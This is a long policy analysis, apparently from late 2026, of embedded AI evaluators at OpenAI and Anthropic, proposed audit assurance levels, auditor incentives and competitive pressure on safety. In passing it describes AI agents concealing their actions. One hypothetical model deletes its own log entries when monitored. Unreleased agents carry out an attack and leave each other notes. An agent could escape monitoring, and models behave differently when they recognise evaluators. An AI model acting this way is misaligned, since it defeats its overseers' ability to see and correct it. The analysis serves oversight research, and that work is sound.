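Transluce's terms are the best documented. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This gives OpenAI a reason to refuse requests only when it can defend the refusal in public, though a list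 of refusals is a poor substitute for the missing evidence.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious limit. At least one of the models Transluce will study is internal-only, and models of this kind carried out the Hugging Face attack. But Transluce will give the SSC its complete, unredacted findings, so the committee, which has no staff of its own, will receive technical evidence that OpenAI's managers have not edited.

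Apollo faces an unusual restriction. It cannot publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule is reasonable in that an employee may be mistaken or may be speculating about another team's work. But it also makes some of the most useful testimony hard to publish, especially accounts of meetings that left no written record.

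### Finding a fault in an unreleased model

Suppose an evaluator discovers that an unreleased model deletes entries from its own activity log whenever it detects that a monitor is running. Employees use the model every day. The evaluator wants the company to stop using it until someone finds the cause, but the engineers in charge think the behavior is a harmless quirk.

A Transluce evaluator would presumably report a danger to the OpenAI contact first. The formal dispute process covers disagreements about access, redactions and "other conditions", so a disagreement about danger might not qualify. If talking to the contact and executives didn't help, Transluce could go directly to the SSC, whose authority over safety measures is probably broad enough to restrict the model's internal use. Transluce hasn't announced when the committee will receive the unredacted findings. If they arrive only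 with the final report, the evaluator would do better to approach the committee at once.

Transluce could not publicly disclose what it had found in the model. It could say that OpenAI had refused a request for more access, or that restrictions had affected its conclusions, but readers would not learn from either statement that employees were using a model that concealed what it had done. It is also unclear whether Transluce could publish the result if OpenAI later released the model.

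Apollo's options depend largely on how it learned of the deletions. If it saw them in training records or in its own tests, it could presumably describe them in one of its two reports, subject to OpenAI's redactions. OpenAI could ask to remove the log entries if they contained confidential details, and Apollo could explain how their absence weakened the public evidence.

If an engineer described the deletions in conversation, Apollo could ask OpenAI to attest that the account was true, or look for the same behavior in records it was allowed to examine. If OpenAI refused, Apollo still could not publish the engineer's account, but it could disclose that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and that this had left a question open, so readers would know to ask about it.

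OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may speak to. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if any other employee approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer who has not been cleared therefore couldn't raise a problem with Apollo privately. After the autumn dismissals, some employees may decide that approaching Apollo is not worth the risk.

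At Anthropic, METR's evaluator would probably first take a warning to the staff responsible for the model or for assessing its risks. It is less clear how the warning would reach the directors or the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Charnock and colleagues examined METR's account of the March trial and found no formal process for escalating an unrepaired fault. They recommend making a senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for the response, and sending serious or unresolved concerns to the board or the trust. METR has more freedom to raise concerns publicly. It could publish the conclusion that Anthropic was using an unsafe model, and Anthropic could only require it to redact certain sensitive details.

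METR has the best route to the public, while Transluce has the clearest route to people who can overrule management. Transluce's route may be more valuable when a danger is still hidden, because the SSC can act without waiting for a report. Its members include Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who could probably understand the finding without an executive explaining it. But if the committee agreed with the engineers, Transluce's announced terms would not let it take the finding anywhere else. Charnock and colleagues would let evaluators take exceptional cases to a government body, but they expect developers to resist this while the arrangements are voluntary.

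### Is this employee-level access?

Few people outside OpenAI think its pilots fulfill Altman's promise. Transluce itself describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators have very narrow access and that only two of the four organizations seem to be allowed to talk to employees.

Von Arx also objected that none of them can read the company's internal Slack, where employees message each other about their work. This seriously limits their ability to find early warnings. The people who saw agents using a message board in late May may not have filed a formal report, but they probably mentioned it to colleagues in writing. An evaluator who can see only approved documents would miss those messages.

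Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI let in four credible organizations without being forced to. But he notes that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord, a set of voluntary promises by AI companies, and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. He fears the company is retreating from that pledge and hopes the pilots will lead to it.

OpenAI's main answer is that the work has only just begun. A spokesperson told NPR that there are no standards for embedded evaluation and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models".

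Developers have some reason to be cautious about letting evaluators work inside the company. A person who works there learns things that no document contains, such as how engineers solve a difficult training problem, and could take that knowledge to a competitor. Internal messages mix safety matters with personal information and unrelated business plans. A developer might also reasonably fear having to hand over an evaluator's notes in a lawsuit. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report on the breach.

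These reasons justify controls more clearly than narrow access. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting evaluators read widely on company-managed devices while limiting what they can take away. Evaluators could also agree not to join a competitor for a period after they leave, and OpenAI's protocols already include cooling-off periods. An evaluator under such a rule may be less likely to carry secrets to a rival than an employee who can change jobs at any time. For some purposes, working on site is safer than testing from outside, because the company does not have to send credentials for sensitive systems over the internet.

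A staged start is easier to defend, because OpenAI has to learn how to supervise outsiders while the evaluators learn how the company's systems fit together. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, though they have not settled the details. If that happens, the narrow terms of the first six weeks will matter much less.

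The dispute with Apollo has made the staged approach harder to believe. In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). He added that OpenAI was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still under way.

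Chen's word "initial" suggests that OpenAI meant to allow more later. But the November announcement had already listed what Apollo would receive in the first stage, including unreleased models, several kinds of training records, monitoring systems and flagged behavior. If Meinke's description is accurate, OpenAI offered less than it had announced even for that stage. OpenAI and Apollo could settle much of this by publishing the agreed scope.

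A narrow assessment can still be useful if its question is equally narrow. METR's first assessment at OpenAI also covers a single training run, but it is meant to find misbehavior in that run, and METR can choose where to look. Apollo is supposed to judge whether models have attempted subversion during internal use, which it could not do with any amount of evidence from one part of one model's training. Nightingale similarly called the access "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment" in a memo.

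Apollo had insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. If the restrictions remain, it can state in its reports which of the four claims it could not test, so that OpenAI cannot present the whole pilot as a pass.

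## What would a full external audit require?

The evaluators who began working inside OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026 mostly answer narrow questions, such as whether one training run taught a model to misbehave. A full external audit would examine whether the company as a whole is as safe as it claims. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues published a detailed design for such audits, in which outsiders verify the developer's claims and judge its practices against relevant standards.

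Several contributors to the paper work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could expect to get some of the auditing work. They therefore have an interest in demand for audits, though the paper states plainly how far existing practice falls short.

### Auditing a company rather than a model

The design covers four kinds of risk: people misusing a model, a model behaving in unintended ways, theft or sabotage of the company's models and data, and harm from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. Auditors would examine the company's models and the software around them, its computing hardware and what it uses that hardware for, and how managers make safety decisions.

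The scope is this wide because an accurate finding about one model may not hold for the whole company. A developer might guard its public chatbot well while its own staff use a more capable version with broader permissions. It might secure its customer-facing service but store its model weights carelessly. It might loosen a filter or give the model a new tool a week after the auditors leave. At OpenAI, an auditor who examined only released models would have had no reason to look at the package server where unreleased agents were leaving each other notes.

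The Frontier Model Forum (2025) takes a narrower view, describing outside assessments as a way to confirm particular tests of dangerous abilities and safeguards, "where appropriate". These assessments are cheaper and expose fewer secrets, but they would not normally cover a decision such as the one on June 27 to let OpenAI's hacking evaluation continue.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

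| Level | Length and cost | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Resulting confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, with its written reasoning and with safety filters on or off; some internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company says | One system has no glaring problems |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Partial access to models' internals; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use, decisions and incidents; interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The auditor would probably have found negligence, or gaps between policy and practice, in the areas examined |
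| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models and training data, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The auditor would have found most concealment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware itself, and inspections at short notice by several independent teams | That nobody has found an unknown way to defeat these checks | The auditor would have found deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |

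The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It describes AAL-1 as the peak of existing practice and counts METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report among the first audits at that level. It concedes that work at this level would not meet some other industries' standards for an audit.

AAL-3 looked very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible when the paper appeared. The paper's contributors thought that with enough early investment, AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. AAL-4 is meant to satisfy even a reader who expects the company to cheat, and it might one day help the United States and China check each other's compliance with an AI agreement.

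The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 probably matters most for dangers that are still hidden. An auditor who relies on the company's statements can discover that a model is good at hacking, but will usually miss a fault in the company's procedures that the company itself has not noticed. Anthropic's overconfident first answer to METR about pressure on its models' reasoning shows how this can happen.

### How an audit would proceed

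The paper's recommendations suggest the following order of work:

1. The auditor and the company choose which claims to check. A vague claim, such as a promise to take safety seriously, has to become specific enough to be false. The auditor keeps the right to widen the scope if problems emerge.
2. They agree on a standard, which may come from the law, industry practice or the company's own safety framework. The auditor records in advance what would count as a failure, so that nobody can adjust the test to fit the results.
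3. The auditor gathers evidence from documents, logs, tests and interviews.
4. The auditor tests whether management could have hidden something. This means choosing samples without the company's help, comparing records that ought to agree, and looking for computing power that nobody can account for. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it.
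5. The auditor reports. The company can correct factual errors in a draft, and its objections go into the record. Directors and relevant executives receive the full report, while the public gets a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair.
6. The auditor follows up by checking repairs and watching for changes. The original conclusion lapses if the model or its safeguards change enough to undermine it.

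A full external audit would require interviews, which are easy to undervalue. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo says auditors "need access to people, primarily", and thinks an auditor with a million documents and nobody to explain them can do no more than an auditor with no documents.

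### Checking one claim

If a developer says that it monitors all internal use of its newest model, the auditor first has to establish what the developer means. "Use" might or might not include automated tests and training runs. "Monitors" might mean that software stores a record, that software scans the record for trouble, or that a person reads the alerts. In spring 2026, OpenAI's monitors covered most internal coding but not the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack, so the accuracy of such a claim would have depended largely on whether "use" included evaluations.

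The auditor could then collect several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What the auditor does | What would support the claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Compares the monitoring policy with a list of every place the model runs | The policy covers every place | The policy omits a test environment |
| Logs | Compares sessions on the servers that run the model with sessions the monitors received | The totals match | The servers ran sessions that never reached the monitors |
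| Samples | Picks sessions at random from the servers' records and looks for them in the monitors' records | Every session is there | A session is missing |
| Live tests | Has an agent do something harmless but forbidden, and tries to evade the monitors | An alert promptly reaches someone who acts on it | No alert appears, or nobody reads it |
| Interviews | Asks engineers when they last worked without monitoring, and why | They describe no such work | They describe a routine workaround |

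The auditor has to sample sessions from the servers' records, because the monitors' records include only sessions that were monitored.

Sampling can show that a monitoring gap is small, but not that there is none. If 1 percent of sessions escaped monitoring, a random sample of 300 would still miss all of them about 5 percent of the time (0.99^300). Finding no unmonitored sessions in a sample of 300 is therefore good evidence that the gap is smaller than 1 percent, but showing that it is smaller than 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 sessions. Even then, a company that ran a million sessions a month could have almost 1,000 unmonitored ones, nearly as many as the agents that used OpenAI's message board. It would make sense to sample more heavily where the danger is greatest, such as in hacking tests and sessions using models without safeguards.

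A random sample could also miss the kind of flaw that METR's evaluator found at Anthropic in March 2026, where an agent could escape monitoring if someone changed a single setting. If nobody had yet changed it, every sampled session would have looked fine. The auditor needs live tests to find out whether an attempt to avoid monitoring would succeed.

At AAL-1, the auditor would probably read the policy, interview a few people and accept a signed assurance. The auditor would begin sampling at AAL-2. At AAL-3, software could compare the two sets of records continuously, and at AAL-4, hardware checks might reveal a server missing from both. The most useful finding for a board would be specific, for example that monitors covered every sampled coding session but none of the hacking evaluations.

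### What financial auditors have that AI auditors lack

Financial auditors also examine confidential records and publish conclusions that outsiders rely on. They have four advantages over anyone who audits an AI developer today.

Financial auditors have settled standards to apply. Accounting rules define when a company may count a sale as revenue, but no comparable rule defines adequate monitoring of an AI agent. Brundage and colleagues note that existing laws contain few substantive safety standards, so an AI auditor may have little to apply beyond the developer's own policies.

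External auditors need licenses, because anyone can claim to be an AI auditor. In accounting, American states license practitioners, and a national oversight board inspects the firms that audit listed companies and can bar them from that work. Congress created the board after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. The paper proposes a similar body for AI, along with accreditation in specialties such as biosecurity.

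Investors can sue a financial auditor over a misleading report, which gives the auditor a reason to be careful. AI auditors might face too much liability, since a small firm could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe and might refuse to examine the most dangerous systems. The paper recommends limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, as long as someone remains liable for any harm.

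Financial auditors also report to the board. In a listed American company, the board's audit committee hires the auditor, and the auditor must report important matters directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a serious illegal act that the company fails to correct, it must tell the full board, which then has one business day to inform the securities regulator. AI auditors have no similar duty. The closest equivalent is Transluce's right to approach OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

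Direct reporting from the auditor to the board would be the easiest of the four to copy, and perhaps the most useful while a danger is hidden. A developer's directors could hire the auditor themselves and insist on receiving the report before management edits it, without waiting for agreed standards or new laws.

Even with all four advantages, financial auditors missed the frauds at Enron and at Wirecard, a German payments company. Brundage and colleagues conclude that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, and that AI auditors should either run unusually deep checks or say openly that they cannot rule out deception.

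### AEF-1, a first standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has written AEF-1, a standard for the terms on which evaluators work. According to Brundage and colleagues, the standard requires that evaluators' pay not depend on their findings and that they disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. Evaluators must be free to choose their methods and decide what counts as success. Readers should be able to learn who did the work, what it covered, and what limits the developer placed on access and publication.

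These conditions would make it harder for a developer to present a restricted test as a thorough one. But disclosing a restriction does not remove it. METR openly stated that Anthropic could veto some of its reviews, and Anthropic still had that power. AEF-1 also sets no standard for how safe a developer must be, only for how evaluators work, so an auditor could meet every condition and still have no agreed basis for calling a company's monitoring inadequate.

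The AI Evaluator Forum has since asked for more. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), its open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that developers should not own or govern their evaluators or have other significant business with them. It also asks developers to admit several organizations and encourage them to publish their disagreements. When much of the evidence is secret, as in METR's November assessment of Anthropic, readers would then at least know whether a second expert had reached the same conclusion.

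NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, published best-practice guidance for third-party evaluators in July.

### Would audits work?

There may not be enough people to do full external audits. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, since nobody else can check that role's work. Supporters of auditing reply that specialist organizations can combine their staff under a lead auditor, that universities have many researchers who could learn the work, and that product-testing laboratories multiplied once companies wanted their services. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. These replies are convincing for the long run, but there still wouldn't be many experienced auditors by early 2027. AI tools could save time, though they made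 mistakes in the Hugging Face investigation.

Developers also worry about leaks. An auditor who works for several of them could carry ideas from one to another, and a small audit firm might be easier to break into than a large AI company. Brundage and colleagues suggest controls like those proposed for embedded evaluators, such as company-managed devices, and also suggest that auditors divide the most sensitive material among themselves. Companies negotiating mergers already protect secrets in similar ways. Software that would let auditors test a model without seeing its weights is less mature, and a trial involving Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used only small models that were not in commercial use. The risk of leaks is therefore a better argument against rushing into AAL-3 than against AAL-2, which relies mainly on samples and partial access.

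Standards and findings can go out of date. The paper proposes keeping the goals of an audit fixed while its methods change, and checking each part of a company as often as that part tends to change. Auditors might review governance once or twice a year, examine training runs and incidents as they happen, and use software to monitor settings that change daily. This is sensible, but there is no agreement on how big a change should invalidate an earlier conclusion. Developers also release models so often that an AAL-2 audit of one model could finish after its successor was in use, so a company would do better to retain an auditor all year than to commission a new audit for each model.

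The hardest problem is that an audit can give false reassurance. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. Blue Bell's directors, for example, heard about a successful sanitation audit in a year when the company's own tests kept finding listeria.

AI models may behave better for auditors than for other people. In August 2026, Transluce found that models gave more cautious answers when they believed they were talking to an AI company's employee, according to Krywko. The effect was small on average, but newer models no longer revealed in their reasoning that they had recognized the person. Auditors should therefore run their own tests and also examine records of ordinary use.

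To prevent false comfort, supporters of auditing would have every report state its assurance level, what it left out and when its conclusions expire. Directors and regulators could use this information well, but customers may notice only that the company passed. The company will have little reason to explain to them that auditors at AAL-1 take most of its statements on trust. Publishing specific findings instead of a single pass or fail would help more than these labels.

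### Has any developer had a full audit?

No frontier developer is publicly known to have completed an audit of the whole company at AAL-2 or above. METR's November assessment of Anthropic came closer than the 2025 pilot because METR had deeper access, but it covered only the automation of AI research and did not assess the company's security or its other safety decisions. Transluce's six-week pilot at OpenAI looks more like AAL-1. The paper had predicted that AAL-2 audits would be feasible by the middle of 2026, given investment in shared methods and in protecting trade secrets.

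SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance with the White House Accord by the end of January 2027, which could bring an auditor's findings to directors. But the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

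The accord also does not say who is qualified to audit or what makes an auditor independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the accord does allow this. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm to check a few documents, or by starting an AAL-2 audit that lasts well into 2027. Lawmakers could set more definite requirements, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* surveys state and federal bills on outside assessment.

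## How do money and competition weaken oversight?

A developer that has promised to hire an outside auditor can choose the firm, negotiate the fee and decide whether to use the same firm again. An auditor who wants more work therefore has a reason to be lenient. The developer is also under pressure to keep going after a warning, because if it stops to deal with the problem, it may lose customers to rivals that carry on.

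### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, many plants there that could pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor. As safeguards, the rules barred audit firms from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certificate for filing false reports.

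Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year randomized trial of a different arrangement, which they ran with the regulator at 473 plants. About half the plants kept the old system. At the others, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate that covered the cost of the work.
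3. They had independent engineering colleges repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, in unannounced visits.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were close to the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit (about $1,050 at the time), and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The flat rate mattered because plants under the old system paid auditors about 24,000 rupees on average, less than it usually cost to take and analyze the samples, so some auditors were probably inventing their results.

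The colleges' readings showed that under the old system, in which plants chose their own auditors, 29 percent of auditors' readings falsely put the plant within the legal limit. Auditors reported airborne particles above the limit in only 7 percent of readings, while the colleges found them above it in 59 percent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because a very clean result would have looked suspicious.

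Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report compliance. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so the change in incentives made the same firms more honest. The plants then reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest ones reduced it most.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not measure the effect of each one. They argue that the changes depend on each other. If nobody repeated the readings, a plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor. Repeating them would achieve little if auditors could still win new clients through a reputation for leniency.

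The regulator in the trial also had real power. In the year before the trial began, it had cut off utilities such as electricity at about a tenth of the plants. An honest audit could therefore cost a plant a lot of money, which gave the plant a reason to clean up. An AI evaluator's report does not yet expose a developer to a similar penalty.

Pollution is also easier to check than most claims about AI. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later, but it cannot measure whether a model will one day try to escape human control. But AI evaluators publish under their own names and need readers to trust them, whereas auditors in Gujarat benefited commercially from being lenient. AI evaluators therefore seem less likely to invent results than to omit or soften them. METR's admission that it held back some unflattering claims about developers fits this pattern.

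### Who pays AI evaluators?

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is the closest to the old system in Gujarat, because Anthropic chose the firm and pays it directly. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic acknowledged in the announcement that money from a shared fund or a government would be better, but neither source exists yet.

The two companies also do a lot of other business together. In December 2025 they formed a joint group to train around 30,000 Accenture staff, and Dario Amodei called Accenture's use of Claude Code "our largest ever deployment", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI*. Anthropic said they would also invest together in a center inside Accenture that designs products for particular industries. Accenture therefore earns money helping clients use the models it evaluates, so finding them unsafe could hurt its own sales.

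Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier. This makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic but gives it a broader interest in businesses continuing to buy AI. Accenture seems to fail the AI Evaluator Forum's test of having no other significant business with the developer. There is no sign that it has softened a finding, though the work is still new.

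METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment for its reviews. But it needs access to models and a lot of computing power, which only developers can easily provide. A developer that dislikes METR's conclusions can still decline to take part next time. Transluce, also a nonprofit, is in a similar position with OpenAI, because the broader assessment planned for early 2027 will happen only if OpenAI still wants it.

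Goodfire has a different potential conflict of interest. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned the idea down because it thought it could be more valuable without a sale. If the report is accurate, the refusal is a good sign for Goodfire's independence. But Goodfire's owners now have reason to think that OpenAI, which Goodfire is assessing, might make them very rich.

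Each of the four changes in Gujarat has a possible equivalent for AI, with its own difficulty.

| Change in Gujarat | Possible equivalent for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | An outside body draws the evaluator from an approved list | Few organizations are qualified, and developers want to vet people who will see their secrets |
| Central payment | A shared fund or a government pays a fixed fee | Someone trustworthy has to run the fund |
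| Repeated readings | A second team redoes a random sample of the first team's tests | Teams can repeat tests more easily than judgments about overall risk |
| Pay for accuracy | Evaluators earn more if they find faults that someone has secretly planted | Planted faults may not resemble real ones |

The last idea resembles the economist David Rahman's proposal, which Duflo and colleagues mention, to test a monitor by secretly changing something and seeing whether the monitor reports it. This kind of test would suit checks on logs and monitoring software, where a tester can add a fault without endangering anyone.

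A shared fund would not be expensive by the industry's standards. If the six companies that have promised to hire auditors each contributed $10 million a year, the fund would have $60 million a year, which would probably pay for deep audits of all six, by Brundage and colleagues' estimates. Anthropic raised more than a thousand times that amount in its stock offering. The main obstacle is that nobody has set up an independent organization to hold the money and choose the evaluators. Anthropic could help by putting some of the $1 billion it plans to spend on evaluation into the fund.

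Government funding would make evaluators more independent of developers than a shared fund would, but the US government buys AI from some of the companies that evaluators would assess, and a new administration could cut the budget. A shared fund is therefore the better choice for now, as long as the companies paying into it do not control it. Neither kind of funding would solve the problem of access, because an evaluator can still learn very little if the developer decides what it may see.

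### The cost of delaying alone

Suppose four developers of equal size each find a similar flaw in their next model, and fixing it would take a month. A developer that delays its release loses $1 billion in sales to rivals that do not delay. But each delay makes an accident less likely, and an accident at any one company would bring lawsuits and new restrictions for all four. Say each delay saves the industry $2 billion in expected losses, or $500 million per company. If all four delay, customers cannot switch to a rival, and each company loses only the $200 million that comes from receiving its revenue later.

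| Who delays | Result for a company that delays | Result for a company that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | | No change |
| One company | Loses $500 million | Gains about $830 million |
| Three companies | Gains $500 million | Gains $4.5 billion |
| All four | Gains $1.8 billion | |

Each company makes more money by releasing its model on time, whatever its rivals do. Yet all four do much better if everyone delays than if nobody does. An agreement could get them all to delay, but only if each company could check that the others were complying, because cheating is most tempting when everyone else delays.

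These numbers are invented and leave out any harm to the public. They are also based on the assumption that every company benefits equally from one company's caution. If a delay saved the delaying company $1.2 billion, that company would gain by delaying alone. Developers should therefore be more willing to act alone on dangers that mainly threaten themselves, such as theft of their models, than on dangers that everyone shares.

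### Anthropic's change of policy

In February 2026, Anthropic used a similar argument to justify dropping the commitments to pause in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the policy research group GovAI, the company's main reason was that if it slowed down and others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

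The second reason is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit, even internally, that it had reached a higher danger level, because reaching one could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, confirms part of this. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the next danger levels within two years. Karnofsky believed the company could not meet the security requirements for those levels in time without stopping or drastically slowing development, perhaps for years. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked dangerous abilities or that the safeguards were on track. But he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments, so it would go too far to say that the old policy led staff to play down results. The employee survey that METR criticized, which told staff what was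 at stake, shows how such pressure might work.

Some critics see the change as a broken promise. They understood the old policy as a commitment to stop, and say Anthropic employees described it to them that way. Karnofsky replies that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that he never expected developers to stop unilaterally. Under the new version, if Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk model, it has to explain its decision in a risk report and compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors.

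The pressure Karnofsky describes is real, but Anthropic could have relieved it without removing the penalty. Factories in Gujarat also had a strong incentive to hide bad results, because the regulator could shut off their power. The trial kept those penalties and made auditors report more honestly by no longer letting factories choose them. Anthropic could similarly have kept its commitment to stop, but let outsiders decide when a model had reached a danger level. That would have been much more expensive for Anthropic, which is probably why no developer has done it.

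It is also doubtful whether a milder policy has made Anthropic quicker to declare bad news. In November, METR was more inclined than Anthropic to think that the company had crossed its AI research threshold. The evidence was uncertain, so this could be an honest disagreement.

### From June to November 2026

In June, Anthropic again argued that a pause by one company, though easier to arrange, would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. It supported a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs" in several countries stopped under the same conditions, Fortune (2026) reported. That same week, in a report quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI said that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab" and that democratic governments should set the rules. Both positions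 are reasonable, but both let a company keep going until somebody else acts.

The Hugging Face attack made this harder to defend. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on developers to improve their models more slowly, and argued that they could do so together without losing their commercial advantage. He proposed three steps: embedded evaluators at each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic could take the first step alone, but Amodei said that the second would need the whole industry and help from governments. One reason is that competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law.

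This division follows the logic of the example above, because admitting evaluators costs a company much less than slowing down. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked for a slowdown, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. A slowdown that applied equally to every company would tend to protect the one in front. The proposal could still be right, but this is a good reason for someone other than the leading developer to set the terms.

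Developers sometimes slow down alone, as OpenAI did when it paused some of Astra's training and testing. It is unclear how much this delayed the release, so the pause is weak evidence of how large a loss OpenAI would accept. OpenAI also had a strong interest in being careful, because it would have taken most of the blame for another attack.

Anthropic's delay in November is a better test because the company has disclosed more about it. Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the delay does shorten Anthropic's lead by that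 much, the company has accepted a significant loss without any promise from its rivals.

But Anthropic also gets many of the benefits. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company moved staff to security and monitoring during the delay and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Fixing them protects Anthropic from theft and embarrassment whatever other developers do.

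Amodei announced a second measure whose benefits are more widely shared. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it to help build later models. The wait is meant to stop AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can follow. Amodei himself recommended 60 to 90 days, and he said the company might lengthen the wait over time. Reuters, which wrote the Straits Times article, saw the shorter wait as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. This is plausible, since a long wait would slow Anthropic's research after every major model while rivals used theirs immediately.

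### Stock offerings and employees' shares

Anthropic's new shareholders cannot vote out its founders, but they can sell their shares. Since the company went public, employees have been able to see every day what investors think of its decisions. The share price fell below its initial $83 in the week before Amodei's announcement, and had risen to $98.85 early on November 30. That rise would have made an employee with 10,000 shares at least $158,000 richer on paper. Each founder gained about $3.8 billion on paper, including shares they have pledged to give away.

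People with this much at stake may find it harder to support a long delay, even if they care about safety. OpenAI's employees faced a similar choice in November 2023, when Sam Altman's removal threatened a planned sale of their shares. The pressure on them could grow again as OpenAI prepares for its own stock offering.

Shareholders lose money if a disaster hurts the company, so owning stock gives employees some reason to be careful. But they can't lose more than their stock is worth, however much harm the company does to others. Suppose releasing a model has a 99 percent chance of raising the share price by 10 percent and a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that destroys the company. On average, shareholders gain 8.9 percent by releasing it, whether the disaster would kill ten people or a million.

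A stock offering can also help oversight. A company selling shares has to describe its risks to investors and can face lawsuits if it misleads them. Anthropic warned investors about its AI research threshold as part of this process. Companies could limit the effect of share prices on safety decisions, for instance by paying the staff who assess risks a fixed salary with no stock.

### Can caution be good for business?

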